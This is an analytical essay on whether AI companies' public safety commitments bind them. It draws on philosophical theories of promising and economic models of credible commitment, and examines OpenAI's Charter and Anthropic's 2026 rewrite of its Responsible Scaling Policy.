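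Owens thinks people often want the right to decide what someone else will do, and not just to know what he will do. If you promise me a lift home, I can insist on it for good reasons or bad ones, even if the walk would do me good. Raz doubted that people have this interest in authority. In later work he held that someone who promises gives the other person a chance to develop an interest in the promised act, but Molina finds that idea too unclear to explain the duty to keep a promise. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy (2025) thinks Raz's general approach may be the most common among philosophers today, but rejects it in favour of Hume's.

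These disagreements matter less when a company rewrites a promise on its website. On all three accounts, a promisor cannot cancel a promise merely by announcing that he has changed his mind. Scanlon and Owens hold that only the recipient can release him. If Raz is right about competing considerations, a company that promised to stop racing could not resume on the grounds that the race had proved more profitable than expected.

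### Whether anyone can promise the public

Owens says a promise is valid only if the recipient accepts it. Someone might refuse a lift, for example, because she doesn't want to owe a favour. But nobody asked the public to accept the OpenAI Charter, and most people have never read it.

Owens's partial answer is that silence usually counts as acceptance, because most promises benefit their recipients. This covers readers of the Charter, including those who came to it years later if Hallie Liberto is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her cases of promises to people who are absent or not yet identified, and her argument that acceptance can come after the duty has begun. A man who puts up a poster offering a reward for his lost dog doesn't know who will find it, but he owes the reward to whoever does. OpenAI could likewise have made a promise in 2018 to anyone who later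 joined because of the Charter. The owner may take down his poster, but not to avoid paying someone who is already bringing the dog back. So a company may withdraw an offer to future recruits, but it still owes earlier recruits what it promised them.

It is harder to say who could release the company from its commitment. If a million people accepted the commitment, none of them can waive it on behalf of the others, and the company can hardly ask them all. This is especially a problem for Owens's account, in which the recipients of a promise are supposed to control the promised act, because a million people who disagree with one another can't exercise that control.

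One reply is that some public commitments are more like oaths of office. A judge who swears to be impartial has a duty that no individual citizen can waive. The philosopher Kyle Fruh argues that oaths bind people without being owed to anyone in particular, and that a good theory of promising should cover them too. On this view, a company could be bound by a published commitment that nobody had read. But people normally take oaths in a ceremony that makes plain what they are doing, while a company publishes many pages a week, and not every confident sentence on its website is an oath. The comparison is more plausible for a document like OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the company's commitments under formal headings.

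### The company and the people who run it

A company may be able to make promises itself, and not only through its leaders, even though it has no mind of its own in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Peter French defended this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He pointed out that a company has an organisation chart and rules for deciding which acts count as its own. When directors reach a decision under those rules, the company can have reasons for it that differ from any director's private motives.

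Christian List and Philip Pettit strengthened the argument in *Group Agency* (2011) by showing that a group's position can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three directors of OpenAI have to decide whether the clause on assisting a rival now applies:

| | Is the rival careful enough? | Is it close to AGI? | Should we assist it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
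| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most board members think the rival is careful enough, and most think it is close to AGI. If the board applies the clause to these majority findings, the company has to assist the rival, even though two members, Ben and Carla, think it shouldn't. A company that reasons this way has a position of its own, and outsiders can hold it to that position.

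Manuel Velasquez rejected this approach in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He argued that only someone who carries out his own intentions with his own body can be morally responsible for an act. In his view, a company acts through other people's bodies and has intentions only as a figure of speech. He also feared that blaming companies would let guilty people hide behind them.

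Even if Velasquez is right about blame, a company may still be able to promise. When a manager signs a lease for a company and then leaves, the company still owes the rent. Raz's definition of normative powers also allows institutions to have them, though he thought the value of those powers would then need a different explanation. If companies couldn't promise, the duty would presumably fall on the people who had spoken for them, so denying that companies can promise would do little to help an executive avoid the duty.

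However, Velasquez's worry about people hiding behind the company remains. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He opposed both placing all the blame on whoever is at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation. He would instead ask what each person did, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

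A chief executive who announces a commitment has the largest share of the responsibility for it. She chose to raise the public's expectations, and her name made the commitment more believable. She should make a serious effort to see that the company keeps it, and if the board overrules her, she shouldn't let the public go on thinking that nothing has changed.

A director who saw the text before it was published, doubted that the company would honour it, and said nothing also helped to mislead people. He could have objected with little risk to himself. A junior engineer with the same doubts could have done much less, and might have lost her job for objecting.

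A new chief executive didn't make the company's existing commitments, but he takes them over along with its debts, and he benefits from whatever trust the company has gained from them. He can't dismiss them as his predecessor's personal opinions. If a commitment was reckless from the start, he isn't to blame for making it, but he is responsible for what the company does about it now.

### Testing two of OpenAI's sentences

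Suppose the researcher asks about the Charter at her interview in 2019. The recruiter, who has the authority to speak for OpenAI, tells her the company means both its mission and the clause on assisting a safer rival. She replies that this is why she will take the job. Scanlon's conditions then give very different results for the mission and the clause.

| What Principle F requires | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Assisting a safer rival that gets close to AGI first |
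|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deliberately leads her to expect a particular act | No; she can expect an effort, but she couldn't name an act | Yes; it will stop competing and start helping |
| It knows that she wants assurance of that act | It knows only that she cares about the goal | Yes; she asked |
| It tries to assure her, with good reason to think it has | It can reassure her about its motives | Yes; she took the job because of the answer |
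| She knows what it believes and intends | She knows that it claims to mean well | Yes; the recruiter told her |
| It intends her to know this, and knows that she does | Only as regards the claim to mean well | Yes; she said so |
| She knows that it has this knowledge and intention | Again, only as regards that claim | Yes; they discussed it openly |

OpenAI's mission statement fails as a promise. The word "ensure" sounds like a guarantee, but the researcher knows that no company can guarantee how a technology will affect everyone on Earth. She could still complain if OpenAI had never meant it, or if the company openly set out to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Otherwise, the mission gives her no particular act to demand.

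The clause gives her much more, although it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. If a plausible rival appeared, OpenAI would still have to make that judgment honestly, and if it decided that the rival didn't qualify, she could reasonably ask why.

Her case would be weaker if she had only read the Charter online. OpenAI may have hoped to reassure readers like her, but it wouldn't have known that she in particular wanted the assurance or had received it, so Principle F, read strictly, wouldn't apply. That reading seems too narrow, since she could have learned from the website everything the recruiter told her about the clause. One could relax the principle to require only that a company know that some of its readers will want and receive the assurance. Scanlon didn't write it with mass publication in mind, and the lost-dog poster suggests that people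 can owe something to strangers.

OpenAI could have avoided most of these difficulties by being more specific. It could have named three outside experts and pledged to stop training larger models within 30 days if two of them judged that a rival met the conditions. The researcher would then know what to expect, and OpenAI could hardly claim later that she had misunderstood.

But if only exact statements bind, a company can protect itself by being vague. Scanlon's principles against misleading people reduce this danger. If a company knows that recruits read a vague sentence as a firm commitment, and leaves them uncorrected because it wants to hire them, it cannot later rely on the vagueness. It owes them a correction before they accept the job, or compensation for anything they lose because the correction came too late.

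### What different people could claim

Suppose the job the researcher turned down to join OpenAI would have paid $100,000 a year more, and she stayed at OpenAI for three years. If OpenAI had carelessly misled her about its intentions without promising anything, Owens, who follows Scanlon here, would have the company put her where she would have been without the false expectation, by paying her about $300,000 less whatever else she had gained by joining. If her OpenAI shares had made her rich, the company might owe her nothing. But if it had promised to assist a safer rival, she could still demand that it do so, because under Principle F her claim doesn't depend on having lost money.

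An employee who is warned of a change can at least stop working, but a donor who gave to OpenAI when it described itself as free from any need for financial return can't recover her gift by leaving. A warning years later therefore does her little good. Even if the founders meant what they said, she could ask that the money, or something of equal value, still serve the purpose she gave it for.

Customers usually depend on narrower statements, such as how a company tests a model or what it does with their data. Most can switch to another product, so prompt notice of a change is often enough. A hospital that has built its records system around one model may need several months' notice, and perhaps help with the cost of switching.

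Legislators might delay a law because companies have pledged to test their models voluntarily. The legislators share responsibility for the delay, since they know that companies can withdraw such pledges, and they could have passed the law anyway. But a company that offered its pledge as a reason not to legislate should tell them before it stops keeping the pledge. Paying the legislators would not make up for the delay, because it was the public who went without protection.

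The farmer in Kenya has no claim of this kind if she has never heard of OpenAI's commitments and nobody made a decision on her behalf because of them. Her complaint would have to rest on the duty not to endanger her, unless some public commitments work like oaths.

### What a company owes after a justified breach

A good reason for breaking a promise doesn't cancel everything you owe the person you made it to. Suppose you promise a friend a lift home but stop on the way to help someone injured in a car crash. You were right to stop, but you still ought to call your friend as soon as you can, tell her what happened and offer to pay for her taxi.

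A company should likewise give notice before it departs from a commitment, except in an emergency, because the researcher might want to leave and a legislator might want to reintroduce a bill. They don't get that chance if the company quietly edits a web page, or publishes new principles that omit the old commitment without saying whether it still applies.

The company also owes them an explanation, partly because it is judging its own excuse. It should say plainly which commitment it is breaking and give reasons that outsiders can check where possible. The researcher learns nothing from "We have updated our approach." If the company says that keeping the commitment had become dangerous, it should publish as much of the evidence as it safely can.

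A company with good reason to break a promise should still do as much of what it promised as it can. If it had good reason to miss the deadline for a safety report, it still owes the report. If competition law prevented OpenAI from working with a rival, OpenAI might still be able to stop racing against that rival, or share research that would make the rival's system safer. A company that had to give up a safeguard altogether should look for another that protects the same people about as well.

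These duties leave open what counts as a good enough reason. A company that promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did can't treat losing customers to a faster rival as a surprise, because that was the obvious consequence of the promise. New evidence that slowing down would make a disaster more likely would be a better reason. Anthropic and its critics disagree about which of these descriptions fits its decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

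## The case for revising a commitment when circumstances change

The pledge Anthropic dropped came from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework setting out which AI capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's defenders say a company should change a rule once it learns that following the rule would make the world less safe. Most people accept a similar principle in private life. How far it excuses Anthropic depends on what the company had promised and what it had said about revising the promise.

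### The policy of 2023

Anthropic (2023) called the first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, "a public commitment to a concrete framework". The framework sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

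Each level had its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that criminal hackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before Anthropic could release one, world-class experts had to try to get dangerous help from the model, probably for dozens of hours on each topic, and fail. Anthropic would test for warning signs at least every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level and the security for that level wasn't ready, the company had to stop training.

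Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", which would make it harder to argue later that it can't afford one.

The company measured the danger of its models against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It deliberately left other companies' models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

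Anthropic could amend the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. It had to publish any change before acting on it. It expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. It envisaged "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

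Anthropic's leaders presented the policy as a firm undertaking. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, described it as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pledge to pause perhaps its most notable feature. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, the chief executive, Amodei (2023), told an audience of governments that the RSP was "a formal directive of its board". He said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it for three months, and that missing its deadlines should directly affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. But he also called it "just a first attempt" and "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways", which signalled that the company expected to change it.

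### From small changes to a rewrite

In October 2024, after finishing its latest tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A clause in that version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without proper ones, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic's models would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares this clause with the version 3 text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

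These changes left the main pledge in place. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

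Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it had committed to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
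|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever it can't meet the safeguards for a model's level | In two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Other companies' dangerous models | They don't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous | Anthropic "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations "unilaterally" |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic will define each level before training models at the level below | Developers should make a strong argument that their models are safe, with no fixed list of controls |
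| Amending the policy | Board approval after consulting the Trust; most updates "incremental" | Board approval in consultation with the Trust; the company "will continually update" the policy |

Anthropic will delay in two situations, both of which cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic will then delay until it can do the same.

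Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in June, has no close competitor, and can't show that the model is safe. It must hold the model back. In September it learns that a less careful competitor is two months behind, and decides that its lead is no longer significant. The duty to delay then ends, even though the model is as dangerous as it was in June. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to keep delaying.

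### Roadmaps, reports and reviewers

Anthropic largely replaced the general duty to pause with duties to explain itself. It recommends what every developer in the industry should be able to show at each level of danger. For example, if an AI system could do the work of a top research team, its developer should be able to argue that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, complete records of its critical development work and closer study of how its models behave. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

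Anthropic publishes its more specific plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the goals as public targets, not "hard commitments", and says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to build an internal method, at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays, for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company made that judgement itself, but it had published the target and the date in advance, so a failure would have been visible.

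Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

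Outside reviewers must examine a report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. Anthropic said in February that none of its models required such a review yet, but that it was already running trials. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk is low.

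Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, it made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but did not oblige itself to do so. On 29 April it gave the Trust the power to ask for outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. It changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, and version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern thresholds, dates, redactions and review, and none restores the general duty to pause. The policy was still in use in November, when Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of it.

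### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument depends on whether its claims about competition are true. Anthropic's other reasons would carry some weight even if its rivals behaved more responsibly.

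One reason to revise a commitment is that dangerous capabilities have turned out to be very hard to measure. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to publish evidence when a model crossed one of its thresholds, and so persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

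Another reason is that perhaps no company can meet the higher standards alone. RAND, a research institute, has described a level of security that would protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. It says this level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left most of its own higher levels undefined, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet and then claimed to have kept its word. It rejected this option because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, since a quiet change to a definition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

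Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, has given the most developed argument against rigid commitments. He helped devise such policies in 2023 and later pushed for about a year to have the RSP rewritten. In his view, a company should seek the most risk reduction per unit of harm to its business. He argues that a fixed rule can push a company into a step that badly harms its business without making anyone much safer, and that the resulting backlash can discredit other safety work. He therefore thinks a company should bind itself to an action only when it's confident the action will still be right when it has to be taken.

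Karnofsky supports this with Anthropic's own experience. The company's old RSP required strong protection against people trying to trick a model into helping with biological or chemical weapons. This was difficult but possible, and he says the policy led teams across the company to work together on it in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. But he saw no way to protect the model weights against foreign governments within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect was much the same. Staff couldn't make sensible plans for a goal like that. He wanted them to work towards targets that were ambitious but within reach, which is how he describes the roadmap.

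Karnofsky also argues that a severe penalty distorts the evidence. If a factory had to close for two years whenever its own inspector reported a dangerous leak, the inspector would look very hard for reasons to call the leak minor. Anthropic's staff were in a similar position, because the company might have to stop if they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky expects them to write more honestly about risk if no automatic pause follows.

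This seems to me the best argument for the change, since it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But part of the problem was that Anthropic's own staff decided when a model had crossed the line, and the company could have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide instead. Its staff also write the new risk reports. They are under less pressure than before, but a report concluding that a model's benefits didn't justify its risks would still be extremely expensive for the company.

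Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future situation, but that nobody can yet describe that situation well enough to promise anything. He says he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main purpose of policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and he wishes the original version hadn't given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. This explains his own position, but it doesn't show that readers misunderstood Anthropic in 2023, when the company used the words "commit" and "unilaterally".

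### The complaint that people relied on the pledge

Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the pledge at any cost. He writes that essentially nobody wants the company to stop purely because it once said it would, and he thanks it for announcing the change in advance. But he objects that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and so made it harder for others to trust the company, and for AI companies and governments to coordinate with one another. He says the company has to face the consequences even if it was right to change course.

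He quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who both defends the change and criticises the company more strongly. Habryka thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable given what Anthropic is trying to do, so the company was right to abandon it. But he also thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy, and that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. This charge is more awkward than the complaint that Anthropic gave in to competition, because if the policy was never workable, the company gained its readers' confidence with a pledge it should have known it couldn't keep.

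Anthropic still commits itself to publishing risk reports and to delaying in the two situations described above, so Mowshowitz overstates the change when he writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". His main point still holds, because the company can amend those commitments by much the same procedure it used to drop the old one. Readers who have seen it drop one commitment have less reason to count on the rest.

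It is harder to establish how many people relied on the pledge, and how. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in the complaint, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important decisions as a result. In a November 2026 essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". He doesn't name the practice. For some of them it was probably the RSP, which the company had advertised as a reason to trust it, but nobody has published a count.

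The argument resumed in October 2026, after an AI bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, listed nine things that he thought raised the question of what kind of company Anthropic really is. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. The fifth item is the new RSP, which Calvin describes as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. The sixth is a separate compliance framework, which he considers weaker and which has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

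Amodei replied on X. By Mowshowitz's account, he accepts that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the draft bill, but defends the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also lists actions that made people safer and cost the company money. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. The company blocks many requests about biology, refuses to sell to companies based in China and has given 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei argues that these sacrifices "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

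The sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about more than money, and they make it less likely that the original pledge was a trick. But they are no answer to Calvin's fifth point. If I promise to look after your children on Saturday and don't turn up, you may think better of me for giving generously to charity that week, but you'd still be unwise to count on me next Saturday. Amodei is defending the company's record as a whole, while Calvin is asking which of its restraints will hold when they become inconvenient.

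### Four questions about the change

A company can better defend revising a commitment if it said at the start that it might, couldn't have foreseen the change in circumstances, gave notice before the commitment came due, and didn't simply keep the benefits the commitment had brought.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the policy would evolve, and it explained who had to approve a change. The dispute is about how large a change readers should have expected. Anthropic had prepared them for incremental updates, and for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency. It calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite", yet it didn't claim that there was an emergency. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky replies that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. That's fair as a general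 expectation, and Anthropic had said only that *most* updates would be incremental. But its examples were changes such as adjusting a test, and dropping the general duty to pause is a very different kind of change, so the critics have the stronger argument on the 2023 wording.

The record also suggests that Anthropic could have foreseen the problem. In 2023 it wrote that competitors' dangerous models wouldn't excuse its own. METR, then called ARC Evals, worked on the idea with Karnofsky and had suggested that a company could include an exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its advice but included only the much narrower emergency clause. The company says in its announcement that it recognised from the start that some of the higher standards would probably be difficult or impossible to meet alone. It had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them.

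The strongest part of the defence is that Anthropic could reasonably have hoped governments would do more to regulate AI. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy came out shortly before the AI Safety Summit in Britain and an American executive order on AI, when, according to Karnofsky, the prospects for strict regulation were close to their peak. He didn't expect political interest to fall as it did, and few people could have predicted the politics of 2026 in detail. But a careful company would also have asked what it would do if governments didn't act, and could have written the answer into the policy. Anthropic's trouble in measuring biological risk is a better example of something it learned along the way, although it had warned in 2023 that such tests were fundamentally difficult.

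Anthropic does much better on giving notice. It changed the policy before it had reached the higher levels, and nobody has shown that it was already required to pause. Mowshowitz, otherwise a severe critic, thinks it much more honest to break a commitment openly in advance than silently later. But the notice was short. Anthropic announced the new version on the day it took effect, so employees who objected had no chance to argue against it publicly beforehand. The next threshold was also getting closer. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

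Anthropic has handled some smaller commitments less well. In 2023 it committed to defining ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped the general form of that commitment on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, and first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. It had done some of the promised work, as the March version of its policy included new thresholds for more dangerous models. But on 14 May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Anthropic argues that such insiders added little to the relevant risks, and it may be right. Still, anyone relying on either commitment learned of the change only weeks before the commitment mattered.

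It is harder to say whether Anthropic kept the benefits of the pledge, because some of them went to others. Anthropic credits the old RSP with better safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it has promised to maintain or improve. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that the principles behind these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The public still has those laws, and undoing Anthropic's influence would benefit no one.

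Anthropic has kept the staff who joined because of its pledge to pause, and whatever goodwill the pledge earned among customers and officials. In place of the duty to pause, it offered them risk reports and outside review. These have some value to people who mainly wanted to know how dangerous the models were, but much less to an engineer who took the job because she believed the company would stop. In its announcement, Anthropic made no offer to people in her position. It could, for example, have let them leave with their unvested shares, which would have cost it little if few people had relied on the pledge.

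## The case that only enforceable commitments count

An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause had no way to hold the company to it. Anthropic's own board could approve the change, and the policy set no penalty for it. Sceptics about voluntary pledges think she should have expected this. In their view, a pledge changes what a company does only if breaking it would hurt the company. Even an executive who made a pledge sincerely may find three years later, when a rival is about to launch a better model, that keeping it would cost a billion dollars and breaking it would cost very little.

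### Cheap talk and credible commitment

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Cheap talk can be useful when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two friends who are trying to meet tell each other where they will be. But *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, explains that a person can't convince others of her private intentions if they know she has an incentive to bluff. An AI company that wants recruits, customers and lenient regulators has such an incentive, so outsiders learn little from its statement that it puts safety first, even if it's true.

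The economist Thomas Schelling described a way round this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but tells the seller he won't go above $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying. He has made his statement true by giving up some of his freedom, so the seller should believe him.

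Schelling applied the same idea to promises. Companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no assurance that it would repay. For Schelling, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Scanlon or Owens might say that a company's promise was binding even if nobody could sue over it, but Schelling was asking whether anyone should count on that promise.

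Another economist, Oliver Williamson, described "hostages" in *Credible Commitments* (1983) as valuable things that people put at risk to protect a relationship, such as a tenant's deposit. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), gives a case closer to an AI company's position. A manufacturer buys one of its suppliers and promises to let the supplier keep its own earnings and to interfere only when that makes both better off. These promises don't enforce themselves, because the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. The supplier in turn promises to take good care of the equipment, but the owner will learn of any neglect late and find it hard to prove. An AI company has similar control to the owner's when it runs its own safety tests, writes the report and decides whether the results are good enough.

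CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as a costly signal, because a company that backs out suffers political, reputational or financial harm. A sceptic would reply that the signal is costly only if somebody penalises the company for backing out.

### When breaking a pledge pays

Suppose a company has pledged to test every new model for 60 days before releasing it. By skipping the tests on its next model, it would gain an amount G. There is a probability p that outsiders will find out. If they do, the company pays a penalty L, such as a fine or damages, and loses future business worth R because people trust it less. It can therefore expect to gain G − p(L + R) from breaking the pledge. If money is all it weighs, it keeps the pledge only when

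p(L + R) ≥ G

In this invented example, G is $100 million, R is $250 million, and L is zero because the pledge, like most voluntary ones, carries no penalty. The company will keep its pledge if the chance of exposure is at least 100/250, or 40 per cent.

That chance depends on whether outsiders learn what the company did and whether they then agree that it was a breach. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of learning that the company skipped the tests. If it had promised 60 days, the breach is clear and p is 0.5. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it can argue that five days were appropriate for this model, and critics may have only a 40 per cent chance of convincing others that it broke its promise. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. An outside auditor might raise the chance of learning the facts to 90 per cent.

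| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | G | p | L + R | p(L + R) | Does it keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pledge, no auditor | 100 | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | Yes |
| Vague pledge, no auditor | 100 | 0.2 | 250 | 50 | No |
| Vague pledge, auditor | 100 | 0.36 | 250 | 90 | No |
| Clear pledge, auditor | 100 | 0.9 | 250 | 225 | Yes |
| Clear pledge, auditor, rival about to launch | 1,000 | 0.9 | 250 | 225 | No |
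| The same, with a penalty of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1,250 | 1,125 | Yes |

With these numbers, an auditor can't make a vague pledge credible. Schelling gives a real example of how vagueness undermines a pledge. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't fixed the amounts it would otherwise have given, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement wasn't believable.

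An auditor also cannot make a company keep a clear pledge when the company would gain more from breaking it than it stands to lose. In the case of the rival's launch, the company would break its pledge even if exposure were certain. Safety pledges are likely to be tested in situations like this, since they restrain a company most when it has a powerful model ready to sell.

The model also leaves out pledges that are changed openly. Anthropic announced that it was giving up its pledge, so there was nothing for an auditor to discover. A company that can rewrite its own pledge risks only the reaction to the change. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller could offer the person who had taken the bet a little money to call it off. The buyer's commitment is therefore strongest if he made the bet with someone who is hard to reach or has no reason to release him.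 An AI company whose board can amend its safety policy can release itself from its commitment.

Reputation could still restrain such a company. Schelling thought that people keep many agreements only because cheating would lose them future deals worth more than the immediate gain. He suggested breaking a large bargain into small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, one may cheat, but if they take turns giving small sums, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Anthropic's regular risk reports could build trust in a similar way, since each gives the company only a modest temptation to cheat. But a company that expects its next model to put it far ahead of everyone else may not think it will need many more deals.

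### The drift towards profit

The model represents the company as a single decision-maker, but in a real company the people who gain from breaking a pledge may be able to overrule those who want to keep it. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports that Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, drew this lesson from Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. He applied Hart and Zingales' phrase "amoral drift" to AI companies, and wrote that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives.

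*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both protected their boards from shareholders, who they feared would press for profit. But a young company can rarely match what top researchers could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays the researchers partly in shares. It may pay a supplier of computing power the same way. The paper argues that these "superstakeholders" have far more power than an ordinary investor, because the company can't work without them.

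OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but if it had held firm, it might have had no company left to govern. Microsoft offered jobs to all the staff, and Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value their own stakes at nothing. In early 2024, staff were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

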